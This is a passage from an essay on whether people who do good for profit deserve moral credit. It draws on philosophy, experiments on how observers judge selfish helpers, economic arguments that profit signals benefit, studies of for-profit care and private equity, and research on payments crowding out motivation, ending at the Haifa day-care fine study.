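Another test is which motive actually moved the doctor. On God and the Good Life's reading of Kant, people deserve credit to the extent that they acted from duty, so an act is very admirable if duty was the main reason for it and only somewhat admirable if duty was a minor one. This deals with the doctor's bad afternoon, but it assumes that each motive contributes a definite share, which may be false. If either the fee or the patient's recovery would have been enough to bring her to the clinic, it is hard to say what it would mean for the fee to have supplied 60 per cent of her motivation. The reading on which duty only has to be a sufficient reason avoids this problem, since the doctor can meet that standard and still enjoy her fee.

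Arpaly's account suggests looking at how much the doctor cares. The more someone cares about a thing, the more it takes to stop her from acting for its sake. So the best evidence comes from cases where the fee conflicts with the patient's interests, as when the doctor could earn $2,000 from an operation the patient doesn't need. Sending him home is better evidence of her concern than any claim that she would work for nothing, though she might only be afraid of a lawsuit. Arpaly warns that behaviour is often a poor guide to what people care about. For example, a professor may be grouchy and never stop to chat just because a tenure decision is near.

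The effective-motive test seems the most relevant of these tests, because the credit is for this act and depends on why she did it. What she would do without the fee, or when it conflicts with the patient's interests, is evidence of her motive. The fee itself is not a reason to deduct credit under any of the tests. If she treats the patient because she wants him to live, she deserves as much credit as an unpaid volunteer who cares equally, though her motive may be harder for other people to judge.

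Working without pay doesn't guarantee credit either. Singh imagines a surgeon who sees a stranger faint from a snakebite and at once cuts the wound to drain it, only because draining venom interests him. The surgeon wants to do this for its own sake and gets nothing else out of it, but he deserves no moral credit for saving the stranger. In Arpaly's example, a charity's phone call wakes a woman on a Sunday morning. She thinks "Oh, why not?" and gives, as long as her credit card is within reach of the bed. She acts for a moral reason, but she cares so little that she shouldn't expect much praise, and a well-paid doctor who worries about her patients at night deserves more.

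### How pure is unpaid giving?

Arpaly's first example of someone whose good works fail to win admiration is Emma Bovary, the heroine of Flaubert's novel. After an affair ends badly and leaves her ill, she sews clothes for the poor and sends wood to women in childbirth. She loses interest in orphans when her next lover appears. Nobody pays her for her good works, but she seems to do them because she loves the romance of being good.

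Defenders of ordinary earning say that much charity has selfish motives too. They cite Kevin Simler and Robin Hanson, who argue that people hide such motives even from themselves, because it is useful to seem kind and easier to do so if they believe they are. Simler and Hanson compare how people would behave if they really had an activity's noble official purpose with how they would behave if they mainly wanted to look good. They report that people give about as much to save 200 birds as to save 20,000, and that fewer than 3 per cent change their giving when they see overwhelming evidence that a favourite charity doesn't work. People also give more when others are watching or when friends press them. If a charity publishes lists of gold, silver and bronze donors, people tend to give the minimum for whichever list they choose.

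Some of these findings are stronger evidence of vanity than others. Giving the exact minimum for a silver listing is hard to explain unless the donor wants to be on the list. Giving the same amount for 200 birds as for 20,000 is easier to explain innocently, because a person can care about birds and be bad at imagining large numbers. Donors who stick with a useless charity may be loyal or stubborn. People give more when watched, which shows that reputation has some influence, but not that it is their main motive. The earlier experiment on giving books to children after house fires is evidence against the idea that givers hardly care about the recipient.

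The evidence shows that we can't assume that someone who helps for free has a purer motive. It also creates a problem for the view that paid work isn't real help because the worker has mixed motives, since much charity wouldn't be real help either. But it can't show that the profit-seeker deserves any credit. If the milk donor turns out to be vain, she deserves less praise than we thought, but a seller who wanted only the money doesn't deserve any more.

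### Rating selfish good below no good at all

Many people not only withhold praise from those who profit from doing good but criticize them. Daniel Pallotta's company raised more than $305 million for charities over nine years, through events for causes such as AIDS and breast cancer research. When it became public that the company was for-profit and that he earned nearly $400,000 a year, he faced so much criticism that the company soon collapsed. By his account, donations from one annual fundraiser fell from $71 million to $11 million. In *Nice Guys Finish Last and Guys in Last Are Nice*, Lin-Healy and Small (2013) suggest that people react this way because they think true altruism involves sacrifice and so is incompatible with any benefit to the giver.

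*Tainted Altruism* (Newman and Cain, 2014) describes four experiments that tested whether people judge doing good for selfish reasons to be worse than doing no good at all. In one, participants read about a man who spends several hours a week volunteering at a woman's workplace to win her affection. Some read that she worked at a homeless shelter, and others that she worked at a coffee shop. On a nine-point scale of morality, the man at the shelter scored 4.75 and the man at the coffee shop 5.62. A third group, who read both stories, rated the two men about equally moral and thought the work at the shelter did more good.

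In another experiment, participants imagined hiring a promoter for a fundraising event. Daniel P. took 5 per cent of what he raised, while his rival charged a flat $10,000 but never raised more than Daniel P. did. Participants who imagined running a charity would forgo $173,470 on average rather than hire Daniel P. Those who imagined a corporation raising money from investors would forgo only $59,090.

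Newman and Cain think that when people hear that a man does good for selfish reasons, they imagine him doing it unselfishly and notice that he has fallen short. They don't make this comparison when he is merely selfish. To test this, the researchers described a business owner who wanted more customers and either gave millions to charity or spent the money on advertising. The donor scored 5.70, lower than the advertiser's 6.34. But when participants were reminded that the donor could have bought advertising instead, his score rose to 6.53. Reminding them that the advertiser could have given the money to charity lowered the advertiser's score to 5.49.

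The last experiment used a real campaign, in which the clothing company Gap gave half the profits from certain products to fight diseases such as AIDS. Participants who read only about the donation gave Gap a moral rating of 7.12. The rating was 5.93 when participants also read that Gap kept the other half, and 6.91 when they were also told that Gap didn't have to donate anything.

*Social Rewards Protection Theory* (Hafenbrädl, 2026) proposes a deeper explanation, that people reserve praise, trust and status for those who sacrifice something to do good, and see anyone who claims these rewards without the sacrifice as a kind of cheat. Hafenbrädl repeated the volunteering experiment and found the same gap. The gap disappeared in two new versions, in which the man told the woman at his interview that he was only there because he wanted to date her. He scored 5.07 at the shelter and 5.09 at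 the coffee shop. About a third of the change came from the coffee-shop man, who scored lower when he was open about his motive.

Other experiments described a resort owner who cares only about money and cleans up a polluted beach because his guests demand it. In one of them, he scored 6.53 if he advertised the clean-up and 6.98 if he kept quiet about it. An owner who instead modernised his kitchen and pool scored 7.15.

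The table shows the main moral ratings, out of nine, from all seven experiments. Newman and Cain ran the 2014 experiments, and Hafenbrädl ran the 2026 ones. The participant counts include people who read other versions.

| Experiment | Participants | Selfish act that helped others | Selfish act that did not, or no charity mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer who wants a date (2014) | 162 | 4.75 | 5.62 |
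| Promoter who takes a cut (2014) | 93 | 5.53 | 6.24 |
| Owner who wants more customers (2014) | 145 | 5.70 | 6.34 |
| Gap's charity products (2014) | 206 | 5.93 | 5.86 |
| Volunteer who wants a date (2026) | 798 | 4.63 | 5.33 |
| Beach clean-up or private road (2026) | 215 | 6.68 | 6.09 |
| Beach clean-up or new kitchen (2026) | 601 | 6.53 | 7.15 |

Selfish good scored lower in five of the seven experiments, by about 0.6 to 0.9 points. The early samples were small, and some of those results only just reached statistical significance or narrowly missed it. But chance is unlikely to explain the volunteering result, which also appeared in a larger repeat of the experiment.

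In the first of the two exceptions, mentioning Gap's profits removed the moral benefit of its donation but didn't lower the company's moral rating below what it would have been with no donation, though people did say they liked it less. In the second, the owner who advertised his clean-up scored higher than one who built a road to his own resort. Hafenbrädl finds the usual penalty in the second experiment after adjusting for how much good people thought each act did. But the clean-up's advantage is that it does more good, so the adjusted result shows how people might rate the owner if removing 30 tons of garbage were no more useful to anyone else than his private road.

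The philosophical accounts of moral worth justify only part of the lower ratings. The man at the shelter and the man at the coffee shop both act for a selfish reason, so neither deserves moral credit. But Arpaly treats love and money as neutral motives, which sometimes conflict with morality and sometimes lead people to do good. If the motive is neutral, we have no reason to think worse of the man at the shelter unless he has some other fault.

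Dishonesty is the best candidate. Both men let others think they enjoy the work, but the one at the shelter is more likely to win admiration he hasn't earned. That could justify a slightly lower opinion of him, though not of his volunteering, since homeless people get the soup either way. This justification is weaker for the resort owner. Participants found him much more deceptive when he advertised the clean-up, but the clean-up really happened, and he isn't described as claiming to have done it out of love for wildlife.

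Hafenbrädl also points out that reserving praise for good deeds that require sacrifice keeps the praise valuable, so that it can motivate people when doing good is hard. This is a decent reason to praise the resort owner less than someone who cleans beaches at his own expense. It does not justify rating him below an owner who leaves the beach dirty and buys a new kitchen. If such ratings affect what owners do, they give other owners a reason to hide their cleanups or not clean up at all.

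The hiring decisions are even harder to defend. Participants who turned Daniel P. down gave up money that would have gone to their own charity, and they weren't protecting anyone from deception, because his terms were clear from the start.

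## When profit shows that others have benefited

Many economists would count Daniel P.'s profit in his favour, unlike the people who held it against him and refused to hire him. If a charity freely pays a promoter and still gains overall, it has received something worth more than his fee. This argument is about three hundred years old, and it depends on conditions that only some markets meet.

### From vice to exchange

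Mandeville's *Fable of the Bees* grew out of a poem about a rich hive full of cheats. The bees complain about dishonesty until Jove makes them all honest, and then their trade collapses. For example, nobody needs a locksmith because there are no thieves. Lynch and Walsh (2003), in *The Mandevillean Conceit and the Profit-motive*, quote the moral: "Fraud, Luxury and Pride must live, While we the Benefits receive."

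This is poor economics. A locksmith with no locks to fit can build cupboards instead, and the honest bees would then have cupboards as well as everything they used to lock away. Mandeville wasn't defending free markets, either. He favoured monopolies, and he wanted the poor to stay poor so that they would work hard for little pay.

Smith's argument is better because it starts from exchange. A baker who wants his customer's money and may not steal it has to offer her something she would rather have. So Smith says that we expect our dinner from the butcher, the brewer and the baker because of "their regard to their own interest", not their benevolence. He also says that an investor who puts his capital where it will earn the most usually does not intend to help the public, but is "led by an invisible hand" to do so.

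Smith did not think this always works. He suspected that merchants in the same trade seldom meet without plotting to raise prices, and he relied on the courts to protect people from one another.

### What a profit measures

Brennan gives a modern version of the argument. He imagines smashing up fifty MacBooks and spending fifty hours sculpting the scraps into a bust of Steve Jobs. If someone pays more for the bust than the computers and his time cost, he has turned things people value into something they value more. If nobody will, he has wasted good computers. The reasoning has four steps:

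1. The cost of the inputs reflects what other people would have paid to use them.
2. Buyers who know what they are getting don't pay more for a product than it is worth to them.
3. So if the price is higher than the cost, the product is worth more to its buyers than the inputs were worth to anyone else.
4. If the sale affects nobody else, people as a whole are better off.

Brennan limits the claim to competitive, unsubsidised markets without significant externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people outside a transaction. If the government subsidises steel, a firm can waste it and still make a profit, because the price no longer reflects what the steel is worth to others.

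Suppose a firm buys inputs for 80 and sells the product for 100 to buyers who value it at 130. The firm makes a profit of 20, the buyers gain 30, and the total gain is 50. Now suppose that making the product also pollutes the neighbours' air, doing them 60 worth of damage. The firm's accounts still show a profit of 20 and the buyers still gain 30, but the net result is a loss of 10.

A tax equal to the damage, of the kind the economist Arthur Pigou proposed in 1920, restores the link between profit and benefit. The tax raises the firm's costs from 80 to 140, which is more than any buyer will pay, so the firm stops production. If it can prevent the damage with a filter that costs 25, it will buy the filter instead. Its costs are then 105, and it can make a profit of 10 by selling at 115.

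| Case | Price | Profit | Buyers' gain | Damage to neighbours | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pollution | 100 | 20 | 30 | 0 | 50 |
| No pollution, and a rival opens | 85 | 5 | 45 | 0 | 50 |
| Pollution, no tax | 100 | 20 | 30 | 60 | −10 |
| Tax of 60, no filter available | no sale | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tax on damage, filter costs 25 | 115 | 10 | 15 | 0 | 25 |

The tax still allows some pollution. If the damage were only 30, the firm could pay for it and still sell at a price that buyers would accept, and people as a whole would be 20 better off. But the government has to know roughly how much damage the firm does. It also has to tax the damage rather than the product, because otherwise the firm gains nothing by fitting a filter. The neighbours get no compensation unless the government passes the money on to them.

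The case of the rival shows that the size of a profit can mislead even when there is no pollution. Competition cuts the firm's profit from 20 to 5, but the total gain is still 50. Profit shows that there was a gain, and its size is the part of that gain the seller kept. A firm that earns a fortune may have done a great deal of good, or it may only lack competitors, so Brennan is speaking loosely when he calls profit "a measure of value added".

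Money is also an imperfect measure of how much people benefit. Brennan himself contrasts a hamburger that earns ten cents from a starving person with a gourmet burger that earns ten dollars from someone rich and well fed. The less profitable sale does more good. Since some benefits earn no profit for anyone, a loss does not prove that an activity was useless.

### Charity without prices

Brennan thinks charities have two problems that businesses mostly avoid. One is that they have no profit-and-loss test of value. He imagines a charity that spends $18 million a year on fellowships for graduate students, small conferences, a Twitter account and blog posts by undistinguished academics. It is hard to say whether this is worth $18 million. A company with the same budget would find out whether its customers were willing to pay more than that.

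The other problem is that a charity's customers are its donors. A restaurant has to please the people who eat its food, but a charity stays open by pleasing donors, who never receive its help and may be wrong about what the recipients need. One of Brennan's examples is a university that puts up a new building when it should be dealing with its mould and rats.

The best reply to the problem of value is that charities can measure their results. Researchers can offer a programme to randomly chosen people and compare them with others who did not get it. Brennan accepts that careful evaluation has shown that some popular projects are useless or harmful, including the PlayPump, a children's roundabout that pumps water. The evaluators did not need a market price to learn this. Measurement works well for deaths and infections but badly for fellowships and conferences, and someone still has to decide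 how many cases of blindness matter as much as one death. But prices don't settle such questions fairly either. A hungry family may offer only a few cents for a meal because that is all it has, so the price test is least reliable for the people most charities are trying to help.

Charities can partly solve the customer problem by giving people cash and letting them choose what to buy. A social business, which sells goods to serve a social purpose, goes further by making the recipients customers. In Brennan's example, it designs a laptop that poor children want and can afford, instead of asking donors to pay for free ones. This gives the children a say but leaves out those who can't afford the laptop. Independent evaluators can also check a charity's work for donors, but this helps only if donors listen, and the evidence Brennan cites suggests that few do.

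The customer problem arises wherever one party pays and another receives the service, not only in charity. For example, a government may pay a company to look after an old man with dementia, who cannot switch to another provider himself.

### Which profit motive?

Some people conclude from the invisible hand that moral concern has no place in business. If selfish sellers already serve the public, then scruples are at best unnecessary, and at worst they get in the way. Lynch and Walsh call this the "Mandevillean conceit". They object that it treats all profit-seeking as greed. A person's goal is one thing and the limits she accepts in pursuing it are another, so they distinguish four types and give them invented names:

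- A lucrepath pursues profit and accepts no moral limits.
- A strong lucrephile pursues profit within moral limits.
- A weak lucrephile pursues something else, such as healing people, and needs enough profit to carry on.
- A lucrephobe pursues virtue and will not seek profit at all.

They then ask what would happen if Smith's baker were a lucrepath, who would sell good bread only while it paid better than bad bread. Such a baker is plausible, since a parliamentary inquiry in 1855 and 1856 found shocking adulteration of bread in London. A baker who wants his customers back usually has a selfish reason to be honest. But he may be retiring tomorrow, or think the customer is a passing traveller, or notice that her screaming children are keeping her from looking closely at the loaf. She can't tell whether any of this is so, so she has to be on her guard every time. If all sellers were like this,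 checking would take so much effort that much ordinary trade would not be worth the trouble.

The law can punish cheats, but Lynch and Walsh argue that laws need legislators and judges who care about justice, and that a society of lucrepaths has none. This slightly overstates the problem. A selfish baker has a reason to support laws against bad meat, because he eats meat, and a government can pay inspectors and have other inspectors watch them. But at some point somebody has to turn down a bribe that nobody would discover, so a market seems to need some people who are honest even when they could get away with cheating. It is unclear how many, though brand names, guarantees and published reviews probably reduce the number.

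None of this counts against profit as a goal. Lynch and Walsh suggest that we might prefer a strong lucrephile to a weak one as our baker, since the strong one will work harder to make good bread cheaply. The weak one may lose interest once he has earned enough for the things he really cares about.

That preference may depend on the trade. *A Strategic Path Forward for Hospice and Palliative Care*, a white paper on American hospices, says that almost all for-profit hospices in the 1990s were family businesses, often run by people who spoke of hospice as a calling. These hospices had a reputation for excellent care, and many prospered. Later, owners began selling to outside investors, and one large chain now belongs to a company that also owns a plumbing business. The white paper warns against blaming all of the field's problems on profit. Still, the early owners sound like weak lucrephiles,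 and a dying patient might well prefer a hospice run by one.

In *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014), the philosopher Joseph Heath gives a more definite account of the limits that firms should accept. He derives them from the reason for allowing firms to seek profit, which is that competition, under the right conditions, supplies people with what they want at low cost. When those conditions fail, economists speak of a market failure, and Heath holds that firms must not profit from one. A firm may drive a rival out of business by making better bread, but not by dumping waste in the river, hiding defects or persuading the government to keep competitors out. This is stricter than Milton Friedman's rule that firms should make money within the law and without fraud. Under Heath's rule, the polluting firm in the example should stop doing 60 worth of damage without waiting for a tax.

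Heath's rule does not require anyone in business to be benevolent, so it is easier to defend than a general demand for kindness. But a firm that pays for a filter may lose its customers to a rival that doesn't, in which case the air is no cleaner. Real markets also tend to fail in several ways at once, and correcting one failure can make another worse. For example, a polluting monopolist sells less, and so pollutes less, than competing firms would. Breaking up the monopoly could therefore harm the neighbours. The rule also barely addresses poverty. A baker who sells only to people who can pay is not exploiting any market failure, even if people outside his shop are hungry.

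### Quality that buyers cannot check

The argument that profit shows benefit assumes that buyers know what they are getting. In 1980 the legal scholar Henry Hansmann described what happens when they don't, which he called contract failure. Suppose a man pays an organisation to deliver food to strangers abroad. He will never see the food, so a for-profit company could deliver half of it and keep the rest of the money. A nonprofit can also have a surplus, but it is not allowed to pay that money out to the people who control it, so they have less to gain from cheating him. Hansmann thought this explained why nonprofits are common in charity and in some kinds of personal care.

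On this account, being nonprofit partly solves Brennan's customer problem, because it gives some protection to donors who can't check what happens to their money. But a nonprofit's managers can still pay themselves large salaries, and since they can't keep what they save, they have less reason to avoid waste.

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that strong incentives can do harm even when nobody cheats. In their model, a worker has several tasks, the employer can measure only some of them, and attention to one task leaves less for the others. Suppose a care home pays an assistant for each bath she gives. She will give more baths and spend less time helping people to eat or listening to them. If this unmeasured work matters enough, the home may do better to pay her a fixed wage, provided she will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. However, a fixed wage gives her no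 extra reason to be quick with the baths.

Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny asked in 1997 when a government should run a service itself and when it should pay a private firm to run it. In their model, as Bergman, Johansson and colleagues explain in *Privatization and Quality* (2014), whoever runs the service can look for ways to improve it and ways to cut costs, but cutting costs also lowers quality. The contract can't cover every aspect of quality. A public manager needs the government's permission to make changes and keeps little of what they save, so she may not bother. A private owner needs no permission and keeps the savings, so he makes more improvements but also cuts costs too much. If a cut saves him 10 and does 15 worth of harm to patients, he still gains by making it, just as the polluting firm gains while harming its neighbours.

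In the model, public provision is better when cost-cutting would do serious damage and there is little room for useful innovation. Otherwise private provision is likely to be better, especially if firms have to compete.

### Evidence from ambulances, hospitals and nursing homes

Ambulances in Stockholm provide a good test of this model. Knutsson and Tyrefors (2022), in *The Quality and Efficiency of Public and Private Firms*, studied the years from 2009 to 2016, when private firms and a public company both ran ambulances there. Dispatchers were supposed to send the nearest ambulance, whoever owned it, and patients could not choose. They compared patients who had called from the same block, an area of about 190 by 140 metres, so chance largely determined who got a private ambulance.

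The county could fine firms whose crews were slow to set off. The private crews responded 8 per cent faster than the public ones and reached patients 7 per cent faster. The contracts had no penalty for deaths, and patients who got a private ambulance were 1.4 per cent more likely to die within three years. That is a small increase on a baseline of 31 per cent, but it adds up to about 420 deaths for each year of service. Private crews also left 32 per cent more patients at home, though the firms earned nothing extra from this because they received a fixed sum. Knutsson and Tyrefors think the likely cause is cheaper staffing, with longer hours, more temporary workers and less training.

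This is close to what Hart, Shleifer and Vishny predicted. However, there were never more than three private firms, so the result may partly reflect how those particular firms were run. The setting also lacked the consumer choice that might have kept quality up.

Evidence from Swedish elderly care points the other way. Bergman and colleagues used data from 1990 to 2009, when about a third of Swedish municipalities opened their elderly care to private providers. To allow for local trends in health, they compared changes in mortality among people aged 70 and over with changes among people in their sixties in the same place. Mortality among the older group and the cost per resident each fell by 1.7 per cent where municipalities had opened up. The study measures the effect of the whole reform, including any improvement that competition produced in public homes, so it can't establish whether private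 homes were better than public ones. It does show that letting in profit-seeking firms need not lower quality.

The most disturbing results come from American nursing homes owned by private equity firms. These firms typically buy a business largely with borrowed money that the business must repay, and aim to sell it at a profit within three to seven years. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) followed about 12,400 for-profit nursing homes, including 1,674 bought by private equity firms. It used records for 4.2 million patients on short stays paid for by Medicare, the government's health insurance for older Americans. About one in six died during the stay or in the 90 days after it.

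A simple comparison with changes in other homes suggests that deaths rose by about 2 per cent after a purchase. But the purchased homes also began to admit healthier patients, which would hide some of the harm. So the researchers compared patients who lived relatively close to a private equity home with patients who lived relatively close to another kind of home. The two groups were very similar in age, sex and health, but the first was much more likely to end up in a private equity home, because people tend to choose a home nearby. If living closer affects a patient's chance of dying only by affecting which home she goes to, any difference in deaths between the groups is due to the home.

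By this method, going to a private equity home raised the chance of death by about two percentage points, or 11 per cent. Gupta and colleagues calculate this amounts to about 22,500 extra deaths over twelve years. A likely cause, they found, is that nursing assistants, who do most of the washing, lifting and feeding, spent 3 per cent less time on each patient after a purchase. But the homes employed more registered nurses, who handle the more medical work, and the increase in deaths was proportionally smaller among the sickest patients.

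The study compares private equity homes only with other for-profit homes, so it doesn't show how they compare with nonprofits. Private equity firms did not pick homes at random, and the method can't fully correct for that. The study is also weak evidence about competitive markets in which customers pay for themselves, because the average home gets 75 per cent of its revenue from the government. The damage to quality was concentrated in homes that relied most on Medicare. Gupta and colleagues also cite work by Gandhi, Song and Upadrashta, who found that private equity owners increased nurse staffing where homes faced strong competition and reduced it where they did not, which is roughly what a defender of markets would expect.

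The homes' own profits were no warning sign either. Their reported net income did not change after a purchase, while their rent, interest and fees to the new owners all went up. The Carlyle Group bought one large chain, HCR ManorCare, in 2007 for about $6.3 billion, three-quarters of it borrowed. Four years later it sold the chain's buildings for $6.1 billion, and the homes had to pay rent on them. The chain went bankrupt in 2018. Investors can recover much of their money from a deal like this even if the patients are no better off.

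Newer research suggests that the problem extends beyond nursing homes to hospitals. In *Deaths Rose in Emergency Rooms After Hospitals Were Acquired by Private Equity*, Miller reports a 2025 study that compared 49 hospitals bought by private equity firms with 293 similar hospitals. Among Medicare patients, deaths in the emergency department rose by seven per 10,000 visits relative to the other hospitals, from a baseline of 52. Spending on salaries in those departments fell by 18 per cent. The researchers think the staffing cuts probably explain the increase in deaths, but they did not test this by experiment.

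Rahja, Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Association of long-term care facility ownership and location on residents' mortality*, compared for-profit care homes with nonprofit ones, which the American nursing-home study did not do. They used records from 2013 to 2018 for 205,079 people who had just moved into Australian care homes, and matched residents with similar health and backgrounds. In cities, residents of for-profit homes had a 13 per cent higher risk of dying in their first year than residents of nonprofit homes. The risk was 17 per cent higher in the regions just outside cities, and there was no clear difference in remote areas. Matching can't rule out differences that the records don't show, such as how frail a new resident really was.

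Profit is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because government homes also did worse than nonprofits in the regions just outside the cities, where residents of government homes had a 20 per cent higher risk of death. Government homes sent fewer people to hospital than the other two types, which could mean that they prevented more emergencies or that they were slower to call an ambulance.

The evidence on private equity is still fairly limited. In *Care or Profit?*, Orewa, Karabukayeva and colleagues (2025) searched five databases for research on its effects in American nursing homes and found only 12 studies that met their criteria. But the nursing-home deaths, together with the studies of hospitals and ambulances, give good reason to worry about strong profit incentives when patients can't judge the care and someone else pays for it.

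Better contracts might help. Gupta and colleagues think private equity owners would behave differently if payments rewarded what is good for patients, and the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights (2026) also proposes changing the firms' incentives. But it is hard to base payments on mortality, the obvious measure. Bergman and colleagues point out that deaths in a single home vary a lot by chance, and that a home paid for keeping people alive would have a reason to turn away the sickest applicants.

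### The belief that profit means harm

Many people distrust profit even where buyers can judge quality for themselves. In *Anti-Profit Beliefs*, Bhattacharjee, Dana and Baron (2017) report seven studies of this attitude. In the first two, Americans judging real companies and industries tended to see the more profitable ones as more harmful to society. In the third, participants thought imaginary organisations did more harm when they were described as "for-profit" rather than "non-profit". In the fourth, participants thought a firm could increase its long-run profits by doing more harm to society.

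The last three studies tried to change people's minds about profit. Participants became less hostile to it when the researchers prompted them to think about a firm's long-run incentives. Prompting them to think about the short run made no difference compared with no prompt. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that people easily see how firms can profit from harming others but tend to overlook how they can profit from benefiting them.

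Some of this is a mistake. If participants think one side of a trade can gain only what the other side loses, they are wrong about most of their own purchases. In the example without pollution, the firm made 20 and its customers gained 30.

It is harder to show that people are wrong about particular companies. Brennan notes that the more profitable firms in this research scored better on an index of social performance. But he doubts that such indices measure the right things, and a profitable firm may score well partly because it can afford to give money away. Even a perfect index would not show that profit caused the good behaviour. The prompting studies have a similar weakness. They show that people's views change when they are reminded of profit's benefits, but a reminder about pollution might change them back, and neither change would show what their views should be.

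The effect of the "for-profit" label may also be partly reasonable. The label should make no difference if two descriptions are identical and complete, but real descriptions are never complete, and the label can be a clue to what they leave out. The Australian results suggest that it is a useful clue when choosing a nursing home. It is much less useful when buying a loaf of bread, because customers soon find out whether the bread is any good.

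Suspicion of profit may also be common among people who teach business ethics. Svanberg and Svanberg (2022), in *The Anti-Egoist Perspective in Business Ethics and its Anti-Business Manifestations*, examined twenty textbooks and ten other books from their university libraries. They found many scandals and very few businesspeople whom the writers admired for making money honestly. They attribute this to the assumption that morality requires self-sacrifice. The Svanbergs are sympathetic to egoism, the view that people should pursue their own good, and readers who are not may find the books less biased than they do. An ethics textbook has an ordinary reason to focus on misconduct, just as a medical textbook focuses on disease. But a student who reads only about scandals could easily conclude that most companies make their money through misconduct.

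## Whether payment weakens the wish to do good

Payment can buy something useful, but it may also weaken the wish to help in people who used to help because they wanted to, and financial accounts don't record that loss. The sociologist Richard Titmuss made this worry famous with his argument against paying for blood, and researchers now call the effect crowding out. Strictly, crowding out is a fall in intrinsic motivation caused by an incentive, and crowding in is a rise. The milk donor would be an example of crowding out if her neighbour's cheque made her care less about giving.

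The idea conflicts with an often unstated assumption in economics that incentives and moral motives add up. Suppose a kind man would give a food bank two hours a week for nothing, and a selfish man would give it one hour for a £10 voucher. If the motives add up, the kind man should give three hours when offered the voucher. Economists call this separability, because the effect of the voucher doesn't depend on how kind he is. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2011), in *Economic incentives and social preferences*, surveyed 50 experiments and found that separability often fails. Sometimes the two motives together achieve less than the sum of their separate effects, which is called crowding out, and sometimes they achieve more.

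Crowding out doesn't necessarily reduce the total amount of help. Suppose that 40 people out of 100 would help unpaid. A payment draws in 15 of the others but discourages 10 of the original 40, so 45 people now help. A different payment draws in only 5 and also discourages 10, so 35 help. A rise in the total therefore doesn't prove that everyone stayed motivated, and showing that some people didn't isn't enough to show that the payment was a mistake.

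Crowding out does make help more expensive. If the first payment is £10 a head, the organiser spends £450 on 45 helpers, five more than she used to get for nothing, so each extra helper costs £90. If payment had put nobody off, she would have 55 helpers for £550, and each extra helper would have cost about £37.

### How money could put people off

The psychologist Edward Deci has argued since the early 1970s that rewards can weaken motivation because people like to act of their own accord, and a reward can make them feel controlled. On this theory, a reward should do no harm, and may even help, if people take it as support or appreciation. In the usual experiment, researchers ask people to do puzzles and pay only some of them. They then stop paying and leave everyone alone with more puzzles to see who carries on for fun.

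Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, suggest that people follow different rules for favours and for purchases. People think they should accept a favour with restraint, because they are relying on someone's kindness, but that they may buy as much of a service as they like. Putting a price on a favour can lead people to treat it as a purchase. The person who helps could also start to see it that way. A neighbour who would drive you to the station for nothing may refuse to do it for £2, because £2 is insultingly low as a taxi fare.

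Money can also change what other people think of a good deed. Bénabou and Tirole, in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006), assume that people differ in how generous and how greedy they are, and that nobody can see this directly. If there is no pay, a person who helps is probably generous. If there is, she may only want the money. Graf, Merz and colleagues (2021), in *Social Norms Offer Explanation for Inconsistent Effects of Incentives on Prosocial Behavior*, set out the model for someone who has to decide whether to help. In slightly simpler notation, helping is worth this much to her:

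*a* + *mR* − *c* + *x*[*pE*(*a*) − *qE*(*m*)]

- *a* is how much she wants to help for its own sake.
- *m* is how much she wants the payment. *R* is 1 if there is a payment and 0 if there isn't.
- *c* is what helping costs her in time, effort or money.
- *x* is how visible her decision is to other people.
- *E*(*a*) and *E*(*m*) are other people's best guesses about *a* and *m*, given what she did and whether there was a payment.
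- *p* is how much she cares about looking generous, and *q* is how much she cares about not looking greedy.

A payment adds *mR*, but it also makes her look greedier and a little less generous. Suppose *a* is 3, the payment is worth 1.5 to her, the burden of helping subtracts 4, and the reputation of someone who doesn't help counts as zero. If she helps in public without pay, looking generous adds 2, so the total is 1 and she helps. If she is paid to help in public, looking generous adds only 1.5 and looking greedy subtracts 2.5, so the total is −0.5 and she doesn't help. In private her reputation doesn't matter, so the total is −1 without the payment and 0.5 with it, and she helps only if she is paid.

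In this example she cares about the cause as much as before, since *a* stays at 3. Economists still call the result crowding out because she helps less, but the payment has only spoiled her chance to show that she cares. A more private payment might solve the problem, though perhaps not completely, because Bénabou and Tirole think that people also want to prove their generosity to themselves.

Graf and colleagues describe an experiment that fits the model well. People could work to raise money for a charity, and some also earned money for themselves. The pay made them work harder when nobody could see that they were paid. When others could see it, they worked only as hard as unpaid people, or less hard.

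Graf and colleagues also think the model is wrong to assume that looking interested in money is always a disadvantage. Nobody minds, for example, that a nurse wants her salary. They replace the fixed penalty with a number that depends on local norms and can be positive. Their test, using a survey about blood donation in 28 European countries, supports this for time off work but not clearly for cash.

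### The late parents of Haifa

The most famous evidence comes from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, in the first half of 1998. The centres closed at four, but parents often came late, and a teacher had to wait with the children. The parents' contract did not mention lateness. Gneezy and Rustichini counted late arrivals for four weeks and then introduced a fine at six randomly chosen centres. These centres posted notices that parents would pay 10 shekels, about $2.70, for each child they collected at least ten minutes late. The centres added the fines to the monthly bill. The money went to the owner, and the teacher got nothing extra for staying.

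The fine was small compared with the 15 to 20 shekels an hour that a babysitter earned, or the 75-shekel fine for illegal parking. After twelve weeks the centres dropped the fine without explaining why. The table gives the average number of late arrivals per centre each week, calculated from the published counts.

| Period | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
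| Weeks 5–8, first weeks of the fine | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| Weeks 9–16, rest of the fine | 18.5 | 9.3 |
| Weeks 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Late pickups more than doubled at the childcare centres that fined parents for them, and they did not fall when the fine ended. With about 34 children in each centre, late pickups rose from roughly one in twenty to one in nine, so most parents still came on time.

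Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations and say that they can't rule out either from their data. One is that a favour became a purchase. At first parents may have thought that the teacher was being kind and that they shouldn't take advantage of her. After the notice went up, they were buying extra childcare and had no more reason to feel guilty than if they were buying bread.

The other explanation, which doesn't involve guilt, is that parents learned from the fine how the owner would treat lateness. Gneezy and Rustichini describe a game with two types of owner, a severe one who can expel children and a mild one who can only charge a fine. Before the fine, parents don't know which type they are dealing with, so they are careful about being late. An owner who announces a fine of 10 shekels shows that she is mild. If half an hour is worth more than 10 shekels to a parent, he will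 now come late more often, even if he has always been perfectly selfish.

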